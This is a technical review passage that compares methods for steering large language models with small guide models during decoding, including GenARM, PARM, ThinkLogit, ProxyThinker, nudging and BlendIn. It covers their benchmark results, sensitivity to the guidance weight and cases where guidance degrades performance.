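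How GenARM compares with best-of-16 depends on the reference model. In best-of-16, the large model wrote 16 complete answers and a 7B reward model picked one. With Tulu 2 7B as the reference, GenARM did better at every size, and it also won when the judge compared the two methods' answers directly. With GPT-4 as the reference, however, best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate and even beat the directly tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the length correction favors when the reference answers are long. The more reliable argument for GenARM is that best-of-16 makes the large model generate 16 times as much text.

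Shen and colleagues repeated the Tulu 2 experiment with a guide that learns from selected tokens. They prompted one model to be helpful and then to be lazy, and compared the probabilities it gave to each token in the training answers. They rewarded or penalized only the tokens with a large difference, so words such as "and" had little influence on the guide.

Their 7B guide raised the 70B model's length-controlled win rate against Tulu 2 7B to 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for direct tuning. That is a difference of about four answers out of 805, so the two methods performed about equally. If the result holds up, GenARM's shortfall came partly from how its guide was trained, not only from the guide's size.

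They also varied α from 0.2 to 1.4 with a 7B model as the large model. Scores rose until α reached 0.8 and then fell, while the answers became less varied across the whole range. A guide can therefore have too much influence even when it is as large as the model it steers.

### Guides for several preferences at once

GenARM can balance helpfulness against harmlessness by running a separate guide for each and weighting their scores. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these guides with a single one that takes the desired balance as an input. The single guide needs less computation, and its scores for the two preferences are less likely to conflict because it learns them together.

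Reward models graded the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers generated at 11 different balances between the two. Plotting the grades gives a frontier, and the area it encloses, called the hypervolume, is larger when the available trade-offs are better. With a 7B model guiding Alpaca 65B, PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.7 and GenARM 114.8. A separate test added humour as a third preference and used a 1.1B model to guide Llama 2 7B Chat. In that test, PARM scored 82.1 and GenARM 44.4.

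Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, improved the guide again and reran the safety test with large models of two sizes. These are the hypervolumes, all with a 7B guide and α at 1:

| Method | Alpaca 7B | Alpaca 65B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.7 | 111.7 | 14% |
| PARM | 109.0 | 120.9 | 11% |
| UniARM | 129.2 | 131.8 | 2% |

The larger model added less when the guide was better. With UniARM, a large model nine times the size raised the score by only 2%. This looks like capping, but the reward models grade helpfulness and harmlessness narrowly, so a 65B model's extra knowledge may do little to raise the score once the guide has set the tone. Scores for the unguided 65B model and for the guide alone would help settle this, but neither comparison includes them.

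In another test, Xie and colleagues used Tulu 2 7B to guide Tulu 2 13B with α at 10. UniARM again had the highest hypervolume, 125.6, compared with 119.2 for PARM and 97.4 for GenARM. But at that weight, the guide largely determines the output. If it gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The second token is then more likely only if the 13B model favours it by more than about 58 to 1.

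### Reasoning and knowledge

The main experiments in all five papers measure preference, using an AI judge or a reward model. None compares reasoning or factual knowledge before and after guidance. Xu and colleagues leave mathematics and coding to future work, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether search helps on tasks with a correct answer.

This omission is serious because a judge can prefer a clear, polite answer with a wrong number in it. A win rate alone would not show a loss like the one on school science questions in Fei and colleagues' rerun of proxy-tuning.

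The missing tests would be easy to run on Tulu 2, since its developers already measured these abilities. In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the 70B model without preference tuning scored 67.3 on MMLU, 73.0 on GSM8K and 68.5 on HumanEval. The directly tuned version scored slightly higher on MMLU and HumanEval, so preference tuning itself did not damage general knowledge or coding. It is unknown whether a 7B guide is equally harmless.

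*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which also uses small reward models to choose between pieces of text, gives some reason to doubt that a general preference guide can judge reasoning. It uses a 0.3B-parameter preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness, but for reasoning it switches to a 7B model trained to find errors in intermediate steps.

Choosing between drafts can work on reasoning tasks when the scorer is suitable. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) tests a related method in which a small model writes the drafts and a separate reward model helps to choose among them. On GSM8K, harder mathematics problems and the science questions in MMLU, this was more accurate than choosing only among the small model's drafts, and in some settings more accurate than choosing among the large model's. But the drafts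 came mainly from the small model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a preference guide would preserve a stronger model's own reasoning.

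## Passing long reasoning from a small model to a large one

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, trying approaches, correcting mistakes and checking results, often over thousands of tokens. Developers usually teach this by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or by distillation, tuning a model on solutions from a stronger one. Both methods take a lot of compute for large models, partly because the solutions are so long.

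Long reasoning is hard to guide because the small pair influences thousands of tokens in a row, and one bad step can spoil the answer. But tuning may change only a few of those tokens. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 50 solutions from a 32B model tuned by reinforcement learning and fed them to its untuned version. The untuned model's most probable token matched the solution at 95% of positions. The mismatches were mainly where the tuned model began a check, tried another approach or backtracked. A small guide might be able to supply those few tokens while the large model generates the rest.

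### A 1.5B guide for a 32B model

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call ThinkLogit, in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. They used the ordinary guidance formula with α set to 1. The large model was Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model that rarely reasons at length. The tuned guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had tuned on 800,000 examples distilled from its R1 reasoning model, and the untuned guide was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

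AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and the AMC set has 40. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a standard mathematics test. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the LiveCodeBench sample has 200 programming problems. Each system attempted every problem eight times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

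| Test | Guide alone | 32B alone | Guided | Guided, retrained guide | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
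| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

The last two columns show 32B models with all their weights tuned. R1-Distill-32B is the proper model for comparing guidance with direct tuning because, like the guide, it was trained on 800,000 distilled examples. s1.1-32B was trained on only 1,000 examples.

The guided model beat both the guide and the large model on every test. It closed 45% of the gap between the large model and s1.1-32B, but only 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-32B. Tuning the large model itself on 1,000 examples therefore improved it more than applying the shift from a small model tuned on 800,000.

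On AIME 2025, the guide capped the large model. The guided model scored more than twice as well as the large model alone, but it got only about one more of the 240 attempts right than the guide did. The large model contributed more on AMC, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where it already outscored the guide. On a scale where the guide's score is 0 and R1-Distill-32B's is 1, the guided model scored between 0.43 and 0.48 on those three tests and between 0.02 and 0.31 on the other three.

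The token limit may also make guidance look better than it is. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on an average AIME 2024 problem. With more tokens, R1-Distill-32B could well have scored higher and widened the gap, though the guided model might also have improved somewhat.

### How a system can beat both parts and still fall far short

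In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the value of a cubic polynomial at 5. The guide checked its work repeatedly and answered 100. The large model went straight through a numbered list of steps and answered 55. The guided model started to write a computer program, dropped that approach as unworkable, derived the equations by hand, flagged a fraction as suspect, rechecked it and reached the correct answer, 15.

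The small guide and the large model fail for different reasons, so combining them can fairly easily outperform both. Suppose a hard problem requires a model to recheck its first attempt and then get the mathematics right. In an invented example, the guide rechecks 80% of the time but then gets the mathematics right only 20% of the time, so it solves 16% of problems. The large model rechecks only 20% of the time but then gets the mathematics right 70% of the time, so it solves 14%. A perfect combination would solve 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If guidance transfers only part of the rechecking habit and disrupts some of the mathematics, both rates might be 50%. The guided model would then solve 25% of problems, which is more than either model alone but less than half of what a perfect combination would solve.

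Some evidence supports this account. Zhang and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of approach, a correction or a check, such as "alternatively", "mistake" and "verify". The large model rarely used these words by itself but often used them with guidance. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, they forced the large model to continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its average answer on AMC grew from 835 tokens to nearly 8,000, but its score fell from 57.2 to 49.1.

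A 32B model tuned directly on long solutions gains a habit of checking, and it can also learn which of its own steps tend to go wrong and how to use mathematics that a 1.5B model never mastered. The guide's shift contains only what the small model learned from the examples, which may be the main reason for the remaining gap.

Guided answers also take longer to generate, mostly because they contain more tokens. In a simple implementation that ran the three models in turn, adding the two small models cut the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. The average guided AMC answer had 4,343 tokens, five times as many as without guidance, so it would take about seven times as long at those speeds. A directly tuned reasoning model would also write long answers.

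### Larger guides

Replacing the 1.5B guide with a 7B model from the same DeepSeek series helped a great deal:

| Guide | AIME 2024 | Gap closed | AMC 2023 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | | 57.2 | |
| 1.5B | 22.5 | 25% | 62.2 | 25% |
| 7B | 35.8 | 68% | 69.9 | 64% |

The gain on AIME 2024 rose from 7.9 points to 21.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that guidance passes on the guide's reasoning ability as well as its style. That may be right, but they don't give the 7B guide's own scores. Even the 1.5B guide beat the large model on AIME 2024, so the 7B guide might have done just as well alone.

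Ouyang and colleagues provide the missing comparison in a similar experiment. They used Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and guides trained by reinforcement learning, again with α at 1. These are average scores over six mathematics tests, calculated from the published results, with the share of the gap to direct tuning in brackets:

| Guide | 7B large model | 14B large model | 32B large model |
|---|---|---|---|
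| None | 39.6 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 1.5B | 44.5 (43%) | 47.1 (37%) | 49.3 (30%) |
| 7B | | 52.0 (85%) | 53.7 (62%) |
| 14B | | | 56.2 (81%) |
| Direct tuning | 50.9 | 53.5 | 58.8 |

Every large model tested with more than one guide scored higher with a larger guide. With the same guide, bigger large models also scored higher, but they closed less of the gap. The Llama 2 arithmetic results showed this pattern with one guide, and here it holds for two.

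The directly tuned 7B and 14B models are also the guides, so the bottom row shows how much the large model added. The 7B guide alone averaged 50.9. The 14B model steered by it averaged only 1.1 points more, which is close to capping, and the steered 32B model averaged 2.8 points more. Steering raised the 32B model's own average by 8.4 points, but running the 7B guide alone would have given two thirds of that gain with much less compute.

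The figures are less exact than they look because the unguided models used greedy decoding while the others sampled, and because the 1.5B guide ran with a different prompt from the one in its training, which probably weakened it. Ouyang and colleagues also measured how similar in direction the shifts of different-sized models were. Guidance closed more of the gap when the directions were more similar, as expected, because the formula uses the small model's shift in place of the large one's.

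### Guides from reinforcement learning, and other model families

Zhang and colleagues tried two guides trained by reinforcement learning. The first was trained on only one or two problems and scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-32B on both AIME sets. Even so, it raised the 32B model's score from 14.6 to 17.5 on AIME 2024 and from 8.3 to 11.2 on AIME 2025. The AMC score did not change, according to the earlier version of the paper.

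The second test is closer to how developers might use guidance now, because the large model could already reason. The untuned guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the tuned guide was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The shift therefore reflected only the effect of that reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned guide | 16.2 | 18.8 |
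| Guide | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B alone | 45.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-32B, guided | 47.5 | 37.9 |

The guide was much weaker than the large model but didn't lower its score. Reinforcement learning had improved the small model by 13.8 points on AIME 2024, while the large model gained only 1.7 points, or about four more correct attempts in 240. On AIME 2025, the large model gained about seven correct attempts. Either gain could be due to chance, and the 32B model may already have been able to do much of what the small model learned.

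The DeepSeek guide also worked on models from other families. Since their vocabularies differ, Zhang and colleagues matched each token, once before generation, to the token in the other vocabulary that was the fewest character edits away. With the 1.5B guide, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B all scored higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 points.

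This result is useful for anyone who wants to reuse one guide, but it provides little evidence about capping because the comparison leaves out the guide's own score on that test. The three large models also differ in both training and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Ouyang and colleagues had more uneven results when they used only Llama models. An 8B guide raised Llama 3.1 70B from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K but only from 26.2 to 33.1 on MATH-500.

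### Where the guided reasoning breaks down

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, and in each of them the model keeps reasoning without making progress.

In a geometry problem about line segments of fixed length, the guided model set up the right equations. The solution depends on noticing that the segments trace out a curve that contains the required point. The model missed this and kept deriving the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens, then guessed.

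In another problem, two players take one or four tokens at a time from a pile. The model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This error hid a simple repeating pattern. Instead of finding the general rule, the model kept working out positions one at a time, although there were 2,024 to cover.

The last example asks for digits in a two-by-three grid whose rows and columns add up to given totals. The model assumed that the digits in each row add up to 9, which led it to the equation 18 = 9. The correct sums are 8 and 19, but the model kept rereading the example in the question and never gave up its assumption.

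The guide had led the large model to check its work, but checking helps only if the model can identify what is wrong and find something better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that keeping α constant makes the problem worse, because the guide keeps pushing for more reasoning when the large model might otherwise stop. They suggest lowering α when the text starts to repeat.

### Retraining the guide on disagreements

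The guide had learned from R1's solutions, not the 32B model's output. To help the guide and the 32B model work better together, Zhang and colleagues trained the guide further on problems that only one of the two models solved correctly.

Both models wrote five solutions to each of several thousand difficult problems from the MATH training set. The guide got 65% of its solutions right and the large model 43%. Zhang and colleagues then paired correct solutions from one model with wrong solutions to the same problem from the other:

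- In 43,209 pairs, the guide's long solution was right and the large model's short one was wrong. These should make the guide push harder where the large model needs correcting.
- In 11,974 pairs, the large model's short solution was right and the guide's long one was wrong. These should stop the guide from spoiling answers that the large model would get right by itself.

They used direct preference optimization to train the guide on 10,000 randomly drawn pairs. Only the small model's weights change, and the retrained guide then replaces the old one in the formula.

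These are the AMC scores of the guided 32B model after different kinds of retraining:

| Training for the guide | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 62.2 |
| Both kinds of pair | 63.7 |
| Only pairs where the guide was right | 57.2 |
| Only pairs where the large model was right | 51.9 |
| Pairs of right and wrong solutions, all from the guide | 58.8 |
| Imitating the large model's right solutions | 44.7 |
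| Imitating the guide's own right solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitating R1's right solutions | 60.9 |

Only retraining on both kinds of pair beat no retraining, by about five correct attempts out of 320. Retraining on either kind alone clearly lowered the score. With only the pairs where the guide was right, the guided model scored exactly what the large model scores without a guide, and with only the other pairs, it scored lower still.

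A likely explanation is that training on only one kind of pair lets the guide judge solutions by length instead of reasoning. If the guide's solution is always the right one, the right answer is always the longer one, so the guide can succeed in training by favouring length. If the large model is always right, the guide can succeed by favouring short answers, which undoes the training that made it useful. Mixing the pairs makes length a less reliable clue, so success in training depends more on telling good reasoning from bad.

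Zhang and colleagues report that training the small model to imitate the guide's or the large model's correct solutions made it better at solving problems alone but made the guided model worse. Chijiwa and colleagues had also found that a small model's own accuracy poorly predicts how well it steers.

The evidence for mixed pairs depends heavily on 40 AMC problems, which weakens it. On AIME 2025, retraining on pairs from the guide alone gave a score of 21.2, almost as good as the 21.7 from mixed pairs and better than the 19.2 without retraining. Across the six main tests, the retrained guide raised the average by one point. It helped most on MATH Level 5 and lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because all the training pairs were about mathematics.

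### ProxyThinker on problems with images

*ProxyThinker* applies the same formula to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Its main experiment steers Qwen2.5-VL models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. These models already followed instructions, so guidance could improve results only a little just by getting them to answer. The untuned guide is the 7B model from the same family, and α is 0.5.

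Three public 7B models, all trained by reinforcement learning, served as guides. One of them, VL-Rethinker, also exists at 32B and 72B, which provides a comparison with direct tuning:

| Test | Guide alone | 32B alone | 32B guided | 32B directly tuned | 72B alone | 72B guided | 72B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.9 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 54.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
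| MathVision | 32.3 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 47.2 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| MMMU | 56.7 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

The first three tests cover mathematics with diagrams, R1-Onevision-Bench spans several school and university subjects, and MMMU has college-level questions that depend more on knowledge. The guided models beat the guide on all of them. On average, guidance closed 93% of the gap at 32B and 45% at 72B. The gap at 32B was small, since direct tuning improved that model by fewer than two points on average and made it worse on MMMU. But the drop at 72B fits the pattern in the other experiments. Guidance improved the 72B model slightly more than the 32B model, while direct tuning improved the 72B model nearly three times as much as the 32B model.

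Guidance did not help on MMMU, where no change was large enough to rule out chance. In one example, guidance replaced the 32B model's own reading of a photograph with the guide's wrong answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems had barely improved the guide's knowledge, so its shift could add little knowledge to the larger model.

The other two guides had more mixed effects. OpenVLThinker-7B scored 25.3 on MathVision, hardly better than its 25.1 before tuning. It still raised the 32B model from 38.4 to 40.8, slightly above the directly tuned model's 40.5. This suggests that a guide shouldn't be judged only by how much tuning improved its own score. But the same guide lowered the 72B model's MathVision score from 38.1 to 36.2, and it isn't clear why. It also lowered the 72B model's score on R1-Onevision-Bench by 1.6 points, and the third guide, ThinkLite-VL-7B, lowered it by 1.8.

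In a smaller experiment, two versions of a 2B guide model learned from the same 15,000 examples of spatial reasoning, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. On a test of visual skills, the imitation-trained version scored 61.0% by itself and the other scored 58.4%. A 7B model that scored 62.7% alone scored 62.5% when steered by the imitation-trained guide and 66.3% when steered by the other. Both guides made the 7B model worse at judging how objects are placed relative to one another, a task on which it already scored 80%.

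### The best guidance weight

For the sweep, *ProxyThinker* varied α from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, using the 32B model. With VL-Rethinker-7B as the guide, the results at the default and best settings were:

| Model | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 32.3 | 54.2 |
| 32B alone | 38.4 | 53.8 |
| Guided, α = 0.5 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Guided, best α | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| 32B directly tuned | 40.5 | 56.9 |

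At its best setting, the guided model scored within a few tenths of a point of the 32B reasoner on both tests. Some of this is probably luck, since choosing the best of 15 settings on the test questions themselves tends to inflate the score.

As α approached 1.5, scores drifted towards the guide's own. This would lower the MathVerse score only a little, because the guide is about as good as the 32B model there. On MathVision the guide is six points worse, so a drift all the way to its score would be serious degradation.

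The chart of these results places the guide's own score at α = infinity, but the formula doesn't converge to the guide as α grows. At very large weights, it selects the token whose probability increased by the largest factor during tuning, even if the guide would almost never write that token. The measured scores were close to the guide's over a limited range of weights, and they might fall well below it at higher weights. Two models can also have similar scores while getting different questions right.

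ThinkLogit was much more sensitive to α. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for Qwen2.5-32B and the 1.5B DeepSeek guide:

| α | AMC 2023 | Average tokens | AIME 2025 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 57.2 | 835 | 8.3 | 1,103 |
| 0.5 | 36.6 | 2,399 | 5.8 | 4,282 |
| 1 | 62.2 | 4,343 | 19.2 | 5,977 |
| 1.5 | 41.9 | 3,381 | 13.3 | 4,875 |

Half-strength guidance scored lower than no guidance on both tests, by more than 20 points on AMC. A low α is therefore not always safer. At any single token, an α of 0.5 gives a prediction between those at 0 and 1, but a long answer can have the weaknesses of both. The token counts suggest that the model stopped using its usual short method without fully adopting the guide's long one. An α of 1 was also the best setting on AMC in a later sweep that included intermediate values.

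In all these runs, the large model wrote the first 100 tokens without guidance, because guiding it from the first token often led to repetition. Without this delay, the AMC score at α = 1 fell to 50.9, below the large model's unguided score.

The kind of guide probably explains much of the difference in sensitivity. Ouyang and colleagues also used guides trained by reinforcement learning, and got reasonably good results on MATH-500 with α anywhere between 0.3 and 1.5, peaking at 0.5. Reinforcement learning tends to change few tokens. The DeepSeek guide was trained to imitate 800,000 long solutions, which changed its whole way of writing, and it steered a pretrained model that wrote very differently. An operator who switches to a guide of that kind would need to test α again.

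### Comparing the sizes

ThinkLogit's main experiment used a large model 21 times the size of its guide. In ProxyThinker's, the ratio was about 5 or 10. The results line up surprisingly well once the size ratio is taken into account:

| Experiment | Guide | Large model | Size ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 7B | 14B | 2 | 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 14B | 32B | 2.3 | 81% |
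| *ProxyThinker* | 7B | 32B | 4.6 | 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2024 and AMC only | 7B | 32B | 4.6 | about 66% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 7B | 32B | 4.6 | 62% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.5B | 7B | 4.7 | 43% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.5B | 14B | 9.3 | 37% |
| *ProxyThinker* | 7B | 72B | 10 | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B | 32B | 21 | 30% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.5B | 32B | 21 | 30% |

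Guides closer in size to the large model generally recovered more of the benefit of direct tuning. A guide half the size of the large model recovered most of it, and one a twentieth of its size recovered less than a third. The guide's absolute size also seems to matter, since at nearly the same ratio a 7B guide closed more of the gap than a 1.5B one. The tests, training methods and values of α all differ, so the exact agreement in the last two rows is a coincidence.

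A much smaller model can be enough when the desired change is simpler. Luo and Chen used Qwen3-0.6B to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, which is more than 50 times larger. Their program runs the small model twice at each step, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to check everything. It multiplies the difference between the two predictions by 5 and adds the result to the large model's logits, but only for tokens that are already likely under the large model. Reasoning became 31% shorter across seven tests, and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%.

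Doubling the weight to 10 lowered the AIME 2025 score by 7.8 points. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B or 4B model at the original weight also lowered accuracy, and it shortened the reasoning by nearly 60%, so a larger guide acted like a higher α. Luo and Chen suggest that the smallest model worked so well because it only has to recognise when the text is about to start yet another check, not solve the problem.

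## Guides that leave the large model worse off

Many of the losses described so far came from a badly chosen α or were small enough to be due to chance. In other experiments, guidance clearly harmed the large model at ordinary settings. Some of these experiments used the guidance formula, and others used nudging, in which the guide supplies single words.

### How nudging works

Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, doesn't add logits. It works in four steps:

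1. The large model writes as usual while its most probable token stays above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the guide reads the text so far and supplies the next word.
3. The large model carries on from there until it is unsure again.
4. If the guide would finish the answer within a few tokens, the program adds that ending and stops.

The guide supplies a whole word because models split words into tokens differently, and a model can be bad at continuing a partial word. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, a 1B OLMo 2 model gives "world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" only 0.0005 after "Hello wor".

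The method depends on the large model being unsure where tuning would change its choice. To check this, Fei and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version on GSM8K. Where the untuned model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would catch over 80% of the positions where tuning made a substantial difference, while flagging only 11% of all tokens.

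Nudging never changes the large model's confident choices. In the earlier harmful example, the large model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, so nudging would not have used the guide. But like GenARM, nudging has no untuned guide to subtract, so it keeps the mistakes the guide made before tuning. When the large model's confidence falls below the threshold, nudging also discards its probabilities for that word.

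Fei and colleagues tested three large models, each with a small guide from its own family, on 11 benchmarks. Nudging raised the large model's score in 28 of the 33 comparisons, left one at zero and lowered four:

| Large model and test | Large model alone | Guide alone | Nudged | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, ARC-Challenge | 78.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, StrategyQA | 62.7 | 50.4 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
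| OLMo 7B, CommonsenseQA | 71.0 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| OLMo 7B, Date Understanding | 15.2 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

In all four cases, the large model alone also beat the directly tuned one, though sometimes by very little. Tuning added nothing useful there, so the guide could do little but harm. In three other comparisons, direct tuning lowered the score but nudging raised it, so a guide can still help when direct tuning fails.

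Nudging also worked when the guide and the large model came from different families. Gemma 2 27B alone solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems, mostly because it didn't follow the instructions. With Llama 2 7B chat as its guide, it solved 65.3%, though the guide alone solved only 25.5%. These results suggest that nudging is fairly safe, with the caveats that all the models date from 2024 or earlier and that the large ones often scored so low alone that almost any guide would have helped.

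### Nine models on six benchmarks

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested nudging on nine pairs of newer models, with a threshold of 0.4. Three guides, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, each steered the pretrained models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The paper evaluated the pairs on GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge and two safety tests, XSTest and JustEval-Safe.

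The results varied much more than in the original experiments. The Llama and Gemma guides had successes both within and outside their own families. The Qwen guide did worst within its own family, where we might expect a guide to do best. It failed on all six benchmarks with the larger Qwen model, but had a mix of successes and smaller failures with the other two large models. The Gemma guide raised the larger Qwen model's GSM8K score by 23 points, so that model could benefit from guidance.

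On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, nudging helped in all four of these cross-family pairings, but the choice of guide mattered a lot. The last two columns show two attempts to improve on ordinary nudging, discussed below.

| Large model | Guide | Words from guide | Large model alone | Nudged | Capped at 15% | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 11 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
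| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | 22% | 11 | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 32 | 67 | 58 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 32 | 54 | 46 | 56 |

On TruthfulQA, one of the large models scored lower with a guide than by itself. It answered 58% of a 100-question sample correctly by itself, while the guides alone scored between 46% and 50%. No guided pair in the main comparison scored above 51%, so the model lost at least seven points with every guide. A seven-point drop on 100 questions could be chance, but a loss with every guide is harder to attribute to chance. As in the four losses in Fei and colleagues' results, the large model was already better at the task than its guides.

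Gan and colleagues first suspected a mismatch between the two models' vocabularies. If the guide supplied a word that the large model would hardly ever generate, the large model might continue poorly from it. They generated 100 tokens with each pair and counted how often the guide's suggestion was among the large model's 50 most probable tokens. Pairs with high overlap did no better. The correlation between overlap and performance ranged from −0.25 to +0.05 across the six benchmarks, and a stricter measure of overlap gave similar results.

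With only nine pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. The test therefore rules out a strong link between overlap and success but could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Whether frequent intervention causes the losses

Gan and colleagues found that model pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse, which they call the intervention paradox. The correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, and performance generally began to suffer when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens.

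One proposed explanation for the harm is a chain of errors. When the large model is uncertain, the guide makes a wrong suggestion, and the resulting text makes the large model uncertain again, which leads to more bad suggestions. In one example, the guide writes a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, and the large model then needs help with the following steps.

Another explanation is that hard questions cause both the interventions and the lower scores. When a question is hard, a model's next-word predictions are less certain and its answer is more likely to be wrong. This could explain why some questions or benchmarks have more interventions and lower scores than others. But it can't explain the difference between pairs on the same benchmark, because they all answered the same questions.

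The GSM8K results also control for differences in ability between the large models, since a weaker model might be unsure more often and score lower regardless of the guide. When Llama 3.1 8B's guide was changed from Gemma to Qwen, interventions rose from 15% to 22% of tokens and the score fell from 59% to 27%. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern when its guide was changed from Llama to Qwen. The questions and the large model stayed the same in each comparison, so something about the guide must have changed both figures.

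This correlation doesn't prove that bad suggestions cause more interventions. A guide with an unusual style might keep the large model unsure even with correct suggestions, and might lower the score for some other reason. The Qwen guide also had the highest intervention rates on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so the correlation on those benchmarks may largely reflect one unsuitable guide. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace some of the guide's wrong words with right ones in the same style and count how often the large model becomes unsure afterwards.

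A high rate doesn't always mean degradation, either. Both pairs in the table with rates above 20% outscored the large model alone, by 16 and 22 points, though they would have gained more with a better guide.

Gan and colleagues also tried capping the guide directly, by rejecting all its further suggestions once it had supplied more than 15% of the tokens. The cap lowered the scores of all four pairs by 2 to 9 points. It removed good suggestions along with bad ones, and it did not help the pairs with the Qwen guide, as it should have if the number of interventions were itself the problem.

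The largest drop came in the pair where the guide supplied only 10% of the tokens on average, which is below the 15% cap. The cap could still have cut off useful help, because the guide's share varies between answers and a model often needs most of its guidance near the start. A running count could pass 15% early in an answer even when the share over the whole answer would have been low.

The intervention rate is therefore more useful as a warning than as a setting to adjust. An operator can measure it on a small sample without knowing the correct answers. Gan and colleagues suggest looking for a better configuration if the rate exceeds 20% and the results are poor.

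### Averaging instead of handing over

Gan and colleagues' own remedy, BlendIn, leaves the threshold in place but averages the two models' predictions instead of accepting the guide's word outright. It calculates a new weight, *w*, each time the large model is unsure:

> w = guide's top probability ÷ (guide's top probability + large model's top probability) + 0.1 × large model's probability for the guide's top token

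> blended probability = w × guide's probability + (1 − w) × large model's probability

The first part of *w* gives more influence to the more confident model. The second part adds a small bonus if the guide's choice is also plausible under the large model. The program caps *w* at 1 and picks the token with the highest blended probability.

Suppose the large model gives the right token a probability of 0.35 and a wrong one 0.05, while the guide gives the right token 0.30 and the wrong one 0.35. Nudging would accept the wrong token because it is the guide's first choice. BlendIn averages the two models' probabilities with *w* at about 0.5, so the right token gets 0.32 and the wrong one 0.20. The right token comes out ahead because the average includes the guide's second choice, which is the large model's first.

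But averaging hardly restrains a confident guide. The large model's top probability is always below 0.4 when BlendIn intervenes, so the formula selects the guide's top token whenever the guide gives it a probability above about 0.63, regardless of the large model's top choice. BlendIn can therefore correct a mistaken guide when its confidence is low, but a confident guide's mistakes still get through, as they do in nudging.

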